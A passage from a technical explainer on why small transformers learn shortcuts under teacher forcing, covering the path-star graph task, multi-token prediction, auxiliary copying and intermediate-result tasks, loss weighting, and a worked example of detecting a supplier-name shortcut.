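In reverse, the network begins with 52 and copies 71, 27 and 18 in turn. It uses the same edges but never has to choose between arms. All three networks can therefore learn to trace a path back from the goal if each step has its own target and the previous node is visible.

In the third version, the researchers replaced the preceding answer nodes with identical filler tokens, so the network had to predict the whole path from the question. GPT-2 Large became accurate on the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it learned to work backwards without being told to. But this training is much harder. The two smaller networks couldn't fit the training graphs, and GPT-2 Large also failed when there were 20 arms or the paths were 20 nodes long.

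In the last row, GPT-2 Large had only the first node to predict, so it had nothing to copy, but it still guessed. A network that learns the cheat therefore predicts the first node about as well as it would if the later nodes had never been in the training data. The cheat doesn't make the first node harder to learn.

Hiding the preceding digits also helped the small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, but reversing the digits helped more. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models trained on novels might similarly learn to write resolutions that follow from the plot so far without learning to plan the plot around them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text.

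### How the graph is presented

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, questioned whether teacher forcing was the cause. The paper proves that a decoder-only transformer, which like GPT-2 reads only earlier positions, can represent a solution. A basic limit of the networks' design therefore doesn't explain why they fail to learn the task.

Part of the difficulty came from the order of the input. When the question came before the graph and each arm's edges were listed together in order, a small decoder-only transformer with ordinary teacher forcing succeeded in all 11 runs, on graphs with two to five arms. But this layout introduces a new shortcut. As Frydenlund later pointed out, the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so the network can find it by position without tracing the arm.

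Overfitting was another part of the problem. With 100 possible names and five arms of four nodes, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ combinations of graph and goal. Even two million training examples would almost never include the same graph with two different goals, so a network can associate the right first node with some accidental detail of the graph. Frydenlund added a second copy of each graph with a different goal, so that only the goal could explain the change in the answer.

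With the edges fully shuffled, decoder-only transformers still failed in every run. An encoder-decoder transformer, whose encoder can read the graph in both directions, solved the three-arm puzzle in 3 of 11 runs, and in 5 of 11 with two extra copies of each graph. Both used teacher forcing. A larger encoder-only network, which learned by filling in hidden answer nodes, solved the five-arm puzzle in 2 of 11 runs without the extra copies and in all 11 with them.

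### Small changes that make the task learnable

The decoder-only transformers finally succeeded in Frydenlund (2025), *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. These networks had eight layers and trained on 100 million graphs, newly generated throughout training so that memorising them would not help. The question always came before the graph. On the unmodified task they still guessed the first node, but several small changes made it learnable:

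- **Hidden nodes:** some of the preceding answer nodes are hidden at random.
- **Ranking:** at each position, the network also ranks all the remaining nodes of the path in order, above every other node.
- **Branching arms:** most training graphs have arms with side branches, but the test graphs do not.
- **Random goal:** in training, the question names any node on the path after the start, while the test always names the last one.
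- **Varied length:** the arms range from one node up to the length shown, in both training and testing.
- **Ordered edges:** the edges of each arm appear in order, but mixed with those of the other arms.

The table gives the proportion of runs, normally out of five, in which the network wrote more than 95% of the paths correctly. All the graphs had five arms.

| Change | Four nodes per arm | Six nodes | Eight nodes |
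|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Hidden nodes | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ranking | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Branching arms | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Random goal | 40% | 40% | not tested |
| Varied length | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordered edges | 60% | 0% | not tested |

With five runs, a difference of one or two successes means little, so the table isn't enough to tell which change is best. The contrast with the unmodified task is much clearer, because the unmodified task failed in every run, even with only two arms.

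All these changes except ranking keep ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing. Branching arms are perhaps the most surprising change, because the networks trained mainly on a different kind of graph from the one in the test. The answer for a branching arm lists the side branch before the rest of the route to the goal. When the side branch ends, no edge leads from the node just written to the next node in the answer, so the network can't copy that next node in the usual way.

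### Too much supervision

Two of the successful changes, using a random goal and varying the arm lengths, still let the network copy every node after the first from the edge list. Frydenlund concludes that preventing this cheat is unnecessary, and that the network needs training examples that break the task into smaller subtasks.

The random goal shows how this works. Suppose the path is again 7, 18, 27, 71, 52. The difficulty of finding 18 then depends on which node the question names:

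| Named node | What the network must do to find 18 |
|---|---|
| 18 | Copy it from the question |
| 27 | Look up one edge backwards |
| 71 | Look up two edges |
| 52 | Look up three edges |

In a quarter of the examples, the network can find the first node just by copying. Once it has learned to do that, it needs only one lookup for the next quarter, and so on. In the original task, the named node is always 52, so the network needs all three lookups from the beginning. Varying the arm lengths provides similar steps, because the first node of a one-node arm is also its goal.

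The original task contains these subtasks, but teacher forcing hides them. If the network had to predict 71 without seeing 18 or 27, it could find 71 by looking up one edge back from 52, which is the first step of the route to 18. When 27 is visible, the network can look up the edge from 27 instead and ignore the goal. The later answer nodes, the correct preceding nodes and the edge list are each useful, but together they make the subtask too easy to teach the network anything about the goal. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration".

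A further experiment suggests that the hard part is tracing an arm rather than choosing between arms. Before writing the path, the network had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs. With four arms, it learned to list the first nodes correctly in numerical order, since all of them have an edge from the start. But it guessed which last node went with each first node, and was right a quarter of the time on the first pair, a third on the second and half on the third. Finding the last node from the first only requires following edges, with no choice between arms. Across all versions of this experiment, only 4 of 80 runs learned the whole task. Frydenlund therefore doubts that the path-star task is a test of planning.

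Frydenlund interprets each successful change as a way of creating subtasks, but doesn't explain why the network needs them, and leaves open whether the cheat does any harm once learned. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew. Success also depended on details unrelated to subtasks. Across graphs with two to five arms, the random goal succeeded in 16 of 20 runs in Frydenlund's set-up, but in only 3 of 20 with a fixed training set, 100 possible names and the question after the graph. Another group had tried the same idea and concluded that it didn't work, which is an easy mistake to make when so few runs succeed.

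Both sides agree that teacher forcing fails on the original task in small networks. They disagree about how far this result generalizes to next-token prediction as a whole. The 2025 results count against a general failure, because next-token prediction succeeds after changes that leave the cheat available. Frydenlund expects the problem to be rare in natural language but more common in symbolic training data, where one token often determines the next.

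### Predicting several nodes ahead

Ranking is a form of *multi-token prediction*, in which the network predicts more than the next token at each position. For any two remaining path nodes j and k, with j earlier on the path, the extra loss is

max(0, 1 − (sⱼ − sₖ))

where sⱼ and sₖ are their scores. The loss is zero once the earlier node's score is at least one point higher. A similar term keeps path nodes above all the others. At the start node, the network therefore has to identify 18, 27, 71 and 52 together, before it has seen any of them as a preceding answer. Finding 71 takes one lookup from the goal, finding 27 takes two and finding 18 takes three, so a single position trains all the subtasks.

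At later positions, the network can still use the cheat to predict the next node. But predicting two or more nodes ahead requires it to follow several edges, so copying from one edge can no longer bring the whole loss to zero. This may be why ranking did better than the other changes on the longest arms in the table.

Large language models had begun to use related methods by mid-2025. Frydenlund's survey mentions DeepSeek-V3, which uses extra modules to predict tokens beyond the next one. It also describes a method by Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) that inserts extra tokens into the training text and predicts future tokens from those positions. A pretrained GPT-2 trained with this method solved the path-star task, and the extra tokens aren't needed after training.

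### Moving later nodes to the front

It is also possible to leave the network and the prediction method alone and rearrange the training text. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, do this with a method called Trelawney, which copies part of the answer to an earlier place, between two special markers. With parentheses for the markers, the example might become:

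7 (71) 18 27 71 52

The copied part could also be 27, or 27 and 71 together. It never includes the first node, which would reveal the decision, or the goal, which is already in the question. Half of the training examples stay in their original form, so the network also trains on writing the path directly.

The start node, 7, has no edge to 71, but the network can find 71 with one lookup back from the goal. If the copied part is 27 instead, the network needs two lookups to find it, but then only one more to find 18. The rearranged text therefore seems to supply the subtasks that Frydenlund considers necessary, although Thankaraj and colleagues don't test that explanation.

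They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 graphs. The table gives its accuracy when the position and length of the copied part varied between examples. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Trelawney, path written directly | Trelawney, later nodes written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% |
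| 2 arms, 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% |

After training with the later nodes, the model could write the shorter paths without writing those nodes first. On longer paths, it still guessed when it wrote the path directly, but it usually succeeded when it first wrote some later nodes it chose itself, much like a person working out an intermediate result on paper.

A model with three billion parameters learned the five-arm puzzle perfectly with next-token prediction on the original data, so failure at five arms is not inevitable. With 20 arms or with paths of ten nodes, its accuracy was still no better than chance, and Trelawney raised it to 100%. Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at computing information in advance, but they compared only three sizes, and the smallest model had a different design.

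The benefits were less complete on other tasks. One task was to carry out an algorithm that finds groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, or to 51% when the model wrote a future step first. Another task was to write short children's stories, which GPT-4 judged. Trelawney made the stories easier to steer, but there is no sign that it made them better. When the researchers specified a future sentence, GPT-4 preferred Trelawney's stories to those from an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time. When both models wrote freely, it preferred Trelawney's only 40% of the time.

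### Which copying helps

Whether copying helps or harms depends on whether the copied element is the one that the main task needs. In the path-star task, the network needs to learn how the goal determines the first node. Suppose the goal changes from 52 to 20. The first node should change from 18 to 64, but if the network has already received 18, the edge list still gives 27 as the next node. The network can therefore copy 27 correctly without reading the goal, so no amount of practice at this will move its attention to the goal.

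When the question names 18 itself, the network also copies one node, and the operation is even simpler. But a different goal would now require a different answer, so the network has to read the goal to answer correctly. The copying items in the letter-string experiment were useful because the network could not solve them without reading the query either.

The reversed path shows that the same nodes and edges can serve either purpose. When the path is written forwards, the network finds 27 from 18, after it has already chosen an arm. When the path is written backwards, the network finds 27 from 71, which it found from the goal, and then uses 27 to find 18. So it matters both whether a copied token appears in the correct answer and which part of the input the network has to use to find it.

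Removing the harmful copying does not fix the problem by itself, since GPT-2 Large still guessed the first node when that node was its only target. The later nodes are useful for training if the network has to work them out from the goal.

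## Choosing what to copy and how much

In the path-star task, the same node could be a useful or useless training target, depending on what the network had to read to find it. Designers therefore have to choose what to copy before deciding how much copying to include in training. Several experiments compare auxiliary tasks, but there is much less evidence on how much of a given task to use.

### Which element to target

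Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained small transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers, each from 1 to 100, and tested them on lists of up to 100 numbers. *Length generalisation*, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training, is a useful test for shortcuts because many rules work only on short inputs.

A two-layer network trained only on sorting got fewer than 1% of the 100-number lists right. More training lists (up to 160 million) or more layers (up to 12) didn't help. The researchers then added an auxiliary task in which the network received a list and one number from it, and had to output the next number in sorted order. Accuracy on the longest lists rose to 52.4%. It reached 92.6% when a tenth of the training lists also contained many repeated numbers, while a network without the auxiliary task scored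 close to zero on the same lists. Repeats are rare in short lists but common in long ones. A list of 20 random numbers from 1 to 100 includes about 18 different values, while a list of 100 includes only about 63.

Two other tasks that seemed just as sensible did much worse.

| Auxiliary task | Example | Effect on long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Successor: find the next number in sorted order | 5 3 1 4 2, then 4 → 5 | Large gain |
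| Fill: finish repeating a list of identical numbers | 5 5 5, then 5 → 5 5 | Marginal gain |
| Count: find the rarer of two numbers | 5 5 5 4 5 → 4 | Worse than no auxiliary task |

All three are copying tasks, since the answer is always in the input. They differ in how the network has to find it. To find a successor, it must compare the given number with the rest of the list, as it must at each step of sorting. To fill in a row of fives, it can read any of the fives.

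Awasthi and Gupta examined the trained networks and found that the networks sort by first finding the smallest number and then repeatedly finding the successor of the number just written. The successor task trains this repeated step, which plausibly explains why it helps. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing which task worked, and they say that a principled way to choose such tasks in advance is still needed.

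Some networks don't need the extra task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers only on sorting, usually with lists of 16 different numbers. All the networks learned to sort lists of that length perfectly. Depending on their random starting weights, some relied on both attention layers and could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly, while others relied on only one layer and could not. These networks had no information about position and were never given lists with repeated numbers, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Still, a comparison with and without an auxiliary task needs several random starts, because the effect of a lucky start could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of the task.

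The networks that relied on one layer also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 7 5 8 6. Neighbouring values are rarely this close in a random list of 16, but they often are in a longer one. As with the repeats, the training data contained too few of these cases, which matter for longer lists, and an auxiliary task could focus on them.

#### Copying the wrong thing

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, gave the auxiliary task longer inputs than the main task to test whether the ability to handle long inputs would carry over to the main task. They trained six-layer transformers on pairs of tasks, including those below.

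| Main task | Auxiliary task, with longer inputs | Did the main task extend to longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Add each pair of digits without carrying, and mark where carries occur | Yes |
| Add two numbers | Subtract one number from another | Yes |
| Copy a string | Find the character that follows a repeated piece of the string | Yes |
| Reverse a string and switch its letter case | Do each of these separately | Yes |
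| Add two numbers | Copy the first number | No |
| Copy a string | Reverse a string | No |

In the successful pairs, the main task typically had training inputs of up to 16 digits or characters and the auxiliary task up to 32. A network trained on the main task alone failed on inputs slightly longer than 16, but with the auxiliary task the best runs often did well up to about 32. For two ways of finding a route through a maze, training on longer inputs for either one also improved results on the other.

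The last two rows are controls. Copying the first number didn't help, even though the network saw long additions in the usual format, so practice with long inputs can't be what made the other tasks work. In 82050465 + 23782955, the network can copy 82050465 without reading the second number or lining up any digits. The control also failed in SmolLM, a small pretrained language model.

It is more surprising that copying and reversal don't help each other, because both reproduce every character of the string. But after each character, a model must attend to the next one on the right when copying and on the left when reversing, so even two copying tasks can require different attention.

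Cai and colleagues also measured how much each task depended on each attention head by replacing the head's output with its average. As the main task improved on long inputs during training, the two tasks usually came to depend on more similar sets of heads. Cai and colleagues found no such relationship between addition and copying the first number. This is a correlation, so the shared heads may not cause the improvement.

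Researchers can rule out some bad choices before training by changing an element that would change the main answer and checking whether the correct auxiliary answer changes too. Copying the first number fails this check, because changing the second number changes the sum but not the copy. Passing isn't enough, though, since reversal passes when the main task is copying. Researchers also need to ask whether the network would find the element in the same way in both tasks. In analogy training, it does when the copying items require it to match a query with an example. For reconstruction, the equivalent question is whether the core feature accounts for enough of the variance the network has to reproduce.

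### When the deciding quantity is not in the input

Some of the successful tasks in the table are not copying tasks. For instance, the model usually has to calculate the sum of two digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, where such calculation matters a great deal.

Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two factors aᵢ and bⱼ. Each digit cₖ of the product depends on a running sum ĉₖ, which combines the relevant digit products with the carry rₖ₋₁ from the previous position:

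ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

For 47 × 36, the calculation goes as follows.

| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer to 47 × 36 is 1692. The 49 in the tens row appears nowhere in the question, and the answer contains only its last digit. A network could copy 4, 7, 3 and 6 perfectly without getting any practice at calculating 49.

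With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole products. A 12-layer network did no better. Both soon learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost, and the two-layer network eventually learned the third from the right. Neither learned the four digits in between, each of which depends on many digit products.

The middle digits still had a large error and were the only ones still producing much gradient, so this isn't gradient starvation. But that gradient didn't lead the network to the right calculation. The problem is more like the one in the earlier model of an attention head that had to multiply two values, where the average gradient didn't favour any position.

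Bai and colleagues then gave the network the running sum as an extra target. They attached a small linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained these outputs to predict ĉₖ at each of the eight answer digits. They added the average squared error of the predictions to the ordinary loss as an auxiliary loss with weight λ. The two-layer network now got 99% of the products right. In its first layer, heads attended to the pairs of digits it needed to multiply, and one head in the second layer attended to all the digits relevant to the current answer.

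The result shows that the network was large enough for the task but lacked a suitable training signal. To supply that signal, the researchers had to know the multiplication algorithm, and they acknowledge that their solution is specific to this task. They didn't test copying. The best evidence against copying is indirect, since it comes from addition, where copying the first number didn't help.

#### Keeping track of progress

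The missing quantity can also be a count of what the network has already done. Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, worked with SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into actions. "Walk left thrice" means turning left and walking, three times over. Their network also predicted two counters, one for the repetitions still to come and one for the actions left in the current repetition:

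| Action | Turn left | Walk | Turn left | Walk | Turn left | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On three tests with new combinations of familiar words, average accuracy over five runs rose from 3–8% to 90–99.9%. Both counters were necessary. The network also predicted the counters during the test and used its predictions as input for the next step, so they served partly as a written record. This makes the result weaker evidence for auxiliary tasks that engineers remove after training.

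#### Intermediate results that a network ignores

Training a network to predict intermediate results doesn't guarantee that it will learn to predict them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a standard network trained to sort lists while predicting every step of *insertion sort*. This algorithm moves each number to the left until it meets one that isn't larger. The loss for the sorted list fell quickly, but the loss for the steps hardly changed. For half of the 64 test lists, the researchers could read a fully sorted list from the network's internal representation by the fourth step, although insertion sort needed at least 14. The network had learned another way to sort, so it had little need for the steps.

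They then designed a network that has to follow the algorithm more closely. When it was also trained to predict whether the current number still had to move, it sorted every list correctly, including lists of 128 numbers. Without that target, it sorted none correctly, even at the training length of 16. The network already had the information it needed for this prediction, but training on the other targets didn't teach it to use it that way. This suggests that one well-chosen intermediate result can help more than a long list of steps, although the two networks also differed in design.

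#### Changing the network or the input instead

An auxiliary task isn't always the best remedy. Awasthi and Gupta also trained networks to add 1 to a number of up to ten digits, with the carries as the auxiliary target. On 15-digit numbers, the auxiliary task raised accuracy only from 41% to 47.7%. Changing the attention formula raised it to 62.1%.

The change compensates for the way attention spreads out as inputs get longer. Suppose the right element has a score of 5 and all the others score 0. The right element gets 89% of the attention weight among 20 elements but only 60% among 100. Awasthi and Gupta multiplied the scores by a learned number times the logarithm of the input's length. A score of 5 at length 20 then becomes 7.7 at length 100, which gives the right element 96% of the weight. In the sorting task, this change alone raised accuracy on 100-number lists from zero to 45.2%, not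 far below the 52.4% from the successor task on the same training data. Combining the two gave 64.8%.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how researchers present it. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of two to six bits, then got every test product right, even with 4,096-bit numbers.

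This is strong evidence that the input format matters, but it doesn't show that a better format makes intermediate targets unnecessary. The grid already contains the digit products, and Wei trained the network to predict the grid's next state at every step. A transformer trained on the same grid also learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when it had to carry out many in a row.

### How much weight to give the auxiliary task

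Studies that use auxiliary tasks rarely test different amounts of them. Awasthi and Gupta split the training data equally between sorting and the auxiliary task and alternated between the two, which corresponds to λ = 1. Cai and colleagues picked a task at random for each training step, so one auxiliary task had the same weight as the main task, and two together had twice its weight. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used λ = 1 by default. In the training that Willkomm and colleagues replicated, copying had a weight of 1.4.

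Roughly equal weights can therefore work, but none of these experiments shows that they are best. Awasthi and Gupta say they didn't try to optimise the balance. Kwon and colleagues compared weights for reconstruction and found that 0.1 worked better than 2. None of these experiments similarly measured how the benefit of a copying task changes with its share of the training data.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the loss is averaged. A successor problem has one output, while copying a list of 20 numbers has 20. If a program mixes equal numbers of both problems and averages the loss over all outputs, the successor task gets 1/20 the weight of the copying task. Alternating between the tasks, or averaging each task's loss separately, avoids this.

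The right λ also depends on the type of loss. A network guessing evenly among ten digits has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. In four-digit multiplication, the running sum for a middle digit is typically around 90, so a network that starts by predicting zero has a squared error of about 8,000. With λ = 1, the auxiliary loss would at first be thousands of times larger than the main one, unless the engineers rescaled the running sum. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients, or trying values of λ that differ by factors of ten, is a better way to choose λ than copying a value from another study.

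Engineers also have to decide how long the auxiliary inputs should be. Cai and colleagues varied the maximum lengths for addition from 4 to 256 digits and found that the two tasks performed most similarly when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. But the main task can't learn to handle longer inputs from auxiliary inputs that are no longer than its own, so the useful range for extending it is from just above the main length to about twice that length.

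Adding more auxiliary tasks can help or harm. Cai and colleagues got better results from two tasks than from either one alone, with each covering a different part of the main task. When Awasthi and Gupta combined their successor, fill and count tasks, the results were mixed or negative. Counting was harmful by itself, so it seems safer to test each task separately before combining them.

Random variation makes all these comparisons difficult. Cai and colleagues used five random starts for each pair of tasks, and even in the successful pairs, some starts failed to extend the main task to longer inputs. Accuracy on those inputs fluctuated a lot during training. A single run with λ = 0.3 and another with λ = 1 would be weak evidence about which value is better.

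### Training together or in sequence

Engineers can train a network on both tasks throughout, or start with the auxiliary task and then switch to the main one. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual version of the second approach, tested on nested arithmetic problems such as max(2, 3, add(4, 5)). Training began with a mixture of modular addition and multiplication and slowly shifted to addition alone. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on addition, compared with about 15% for networks of the same size trained only on addition.

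Training networks to find the maximum and the median before moving to addition also worked, allowing them to learn addition with about a seventh of the parameters they would otherwise need. In either kind of early training, the networks learned properties of the numbers that remained useful for addition, such as their order or whether they are odd or even.

Larger models can benefit from earlier training in a similar way. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in SmolLM's pretraining, and the later ones handled longer additions and mazes better. In *Beyond Single-Task*, Hu et al. (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on many other tasks, then fine-tuned it on additions of one to five digits. It got 95% of 30-digit additions right.

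None of these experiments directly compares joint training with sequential training on a copying task. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) makes this comparison for two other tasks, classifying the nodes of a graph and predicting its missing links. Where neighbouring nodes tended to have different labels, training on both tasks together was more reliable than reusing a network trained on one of them. However, some combinations improved one task but worsened the other enough to cancel the gain.

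Shortcuts are a further reason to keep the auxiliary task until the end of training. Training on addition alone helps preserve the number properties that the networks learned earlier, because addition depends on them. But if a classifier can get nearly every training photograph right by looking at grass, training on classification alone does little to preserve what it learned about cows. Once the auxiliary task is removed, little in the loss stops the network from returning to the shortcut. This follows from how the loss works, but it still needs a direct test.

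### Proposed conditions for joint training to help

Awasthi, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, propose a more general way to choose auxiliary tasks, by deriving them from the structure of the main task. They prove that, under assumptions that can be checked, a network that does well on both the main task and these auxiliary tasks will also handle longer inputs. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce such a network. In experiments on sorting, reversal and other artificial problems, though, training on the auxiliary tasks substantially improved performance on longer inputs.

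Both et al. propose that tasks help each other only if they are *compatible*, meaning they benefit from the same representation of the input. They measured the smallest network that could learn a task, either alone or together with another task. Combining a hard task with a compatible easy one reduced this size by a factor of two to seven. Tasks that looked similar often failed to help each other. For instance, adding a task that alternates between addition and subtraction did not make addition easier to learn.

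Multiplication helped with addition only when the modulus was not prime, perhaps because the results then have patterns that are easy to learn. With modulus 10, for example, 27 of the 100 possible products of two digits end in 0 and only 4 end in 1, and a product is even whenever either factor is. A network can therefore make early progress by learning which numbers are even or divisible by 5. With the prime modulus 11, every result except zero is equally common, so there are fewer such patterns.

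To test whether number properties were responsible, the researchers replaced the addition table with a random one. Practice at finding the maximum and median now made the table harder to learn, as their explanation predicts. But the explanation doesn't predict how much a new pair of tasks will help, and the researchers tested it only on small networks and artificial problems.

In *Why is A+B Better Than B?*, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues describe solving a task as following a path through a graph. Joint training helps most when neither task covers the whole path needed for the main task but the two together do. They call this the *joint-dominance regime*. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and training on the main task covers only six. If the network has an even chance of getting each of the other four right, it completes the path about 6% of the time (1/2⁴). Each further uncovered step halves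 that chance. An auxiliary task that covers the four missing steps removes the problem.

Engineers can therefore check whether the tasks share skills, whether together they cover the whole solution, and whether the network can already partly solve the auxiliary task before joint training. The long additions of Cai and colleagues seem to meet these conditions, because the auxiliary task covered digit positions that the main task never reached in training. The letter-string puzzles fit less well, because each ordinary puzzle already required every step of the solution and copying only made those steps easier to learn.

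These proposals help rule out tasks, but choosing one still takes experiments. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) describes measuring how related two tasks are and preventing one from harming the other as a "critical open challenge". The proposals also mostly concern networks that fail to learn or extend a task, not networks that already fit their training data with a spurious feature.

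### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a transformer to read an order and the matching delivery note and decide whether to accept the delivery or query it. It has 10,000 past decisions by its clerks. The right decision depends on what is missing, but the clerks let small shortages of cheap items pass, so no simple formula gives the answer. One supplier, Harlow, often delivered too little, and in 95% of the records the clerks queried Harlow's deliveries and accepted everyone else's. A typical record reads:

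- **Supplier:** Harlow
- **Ordered:** bolts 40, hinges 12, screws 75
- **Delivered:** hinges 12, screws 70, bolts 40

The network could get 95% of the records right from the supplier's name alone. The company considers three copying tasks and checks what happens to each answer if the delivery contains 75 screws instead of 70.

| What the network copies | Answer for this record | Answer with 75 screws delivered |
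|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Harlow | Harlow |
| Quantity ordered of each item | 40, 12, 75 | 40, 12, 75 |
| Quantity delivered of each ordered item | 40, 12, 70 | 40, 12, 75 |

Only the delivered quantities change. To copy them in the order of the original list, the network has to find each item's name in the delivery note. It has to do the same to notice a shortage. Copying the ordered quantities would be like copying the first number in an addition problem.

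The chosen task has its own shortcut, because most items arrive in full and the network could usually get the right number by copying the quantity ordered. The company can prevent this by making extra delivery notes in which half the quantities differ from the order. It should also shuffle the items and vary their number, so the network can't learn to read from a fixed position. Nobody knows what a clerk would have decided about these invented deliveries, so they should count only towards the copying loss.

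Copying is enough as long as each delivered quantity appears in the note. If the screws sometimes arrive in two batches, of 40 and 30, the total of 70 doesn't appear in the note. The network should then predict the total for each item, as the multiplication network predicted the running sum.

The company adds the copying task as a second output on the same records, so that the network has to match the items in every record it makes a decision about. Each record has three quantities to copy but only one decision, so the company averages the two losses separately. It tries weights of λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, with five random starts for each, because no published result shows which weight is right for this problem. It chooses the weight by accuracy on held-out records of complete deliveries from Harlow and seriously short ones from other suppliers, rather than by copying accuracy.

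The company keeps both tasks in the loss until training ends, because the networks could otherwise make most of the decisions from the supplier's name alone. For comparison, it trains one set of networks without copying and another that copies the ordered quantities. If copying the ordered quantities helps as much as copying the delivered quantities, the improvement probably didn't come from matching the two lists.

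If the networks copy the delivered quantities almost perfectly but still query Harlow's complete deliveries, more copying practice would help less than hiding the supplier's name or giving more weight to the 500 records that break the pattern.

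## Checking whether the shortcut is gone or has moved

High copying accuracy can hide several problems. The network may represent the decisive element but not use it for the main task. In the delivery example, it could copy the delivered quantities almost perfectly and still decide by the supplier's name. A network may also copy using a rule that works only on the practice items, or copy an answer it should have calculated.

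### Copying by matching the local context

Even leading language models of mid-2026 had trouble copying a string exactly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, each made of only two different symbols. Some strings were random but uneven, with about 95% a's and 5% b's. Others contained nested repeats, built by starting with one symbol and repeatedly writing the string so far, a random symbol, and the string again. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In a more practical task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 simulated measurements into a Python list.

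All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and their accuracy was often well below 50% on the longer ones. A single mistake counted as failure, so a model that got each symbol right 99.9% of the time would pass on only 37% of 1,000-symbol strings. Reasoning was off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set to low for Gemini. The tests date from June 2026 and don't cover newer models.

The kind of mistake a model makes is more revealing than the number of mistakes. In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters to make a 1,000-letter string, then flipped each letter with a chosen probability. When that probability is 2%, a four-letter block survives intact 92% of the time, and when it is 20%, 41% of the time. All three models in this test did worse when more blocks survived, although a more regular string might seem easier to copy.

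Wen and colleagues suggest that the models copy partly by matching the local context, as an induction head does. Suppose the input is a b b a a b b b and the model has copied the first seven letters. If it searches the input for the last three letters it wrote, a b b, it finds them twice, followed once by a and once by b. A rule based on position would read the eighth letter.

Training can produce this shortcut in small transformers. Networks trained on strings of up to 100 symbols drawn uniformly at random copied new strings of that kind perfectly, but did poorly on strings drawn from uneven distributions. Long sequences rarely repeat in uniformly random strings, so matching the most recent symbols to their earlier occurrence nearly always finds the right place to copy from. Training on uneven strings fixed the poor copying for strings up to the training length, but not for longer ones.

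#### Giving each token a row and a column

These networks have difficulty using position because the distance back to the next symbol to copy depends on the string's length. With a three-token separator, that symbol is 102 places back for a string of 100 symbols and 502 for a string of 500. The standard position encoding, RoPE, rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions, which makes it easy to attend a fixed distance back but not a varying one.

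Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number r and a column number c. The token after (r, c) is at

(r, c + 1), or (r + 1, 0) if the token at (r, c) is a line break

Half of the encoding represents the row and the other half represents the column. If a line break separates the input from the copy, the symbol to copy is always one row up and a fixed number of columns away. One-layer networks trained on strings of up to 100 symbols then perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length.

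The researchers also trained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them to copy uneven strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often two models with 1.4 billion parameters copied whole strings of different lengths correctly.

| Encoding and test strings | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, uneven | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE, uneven | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
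| RoPE, nested repeats | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE, nested repeats | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

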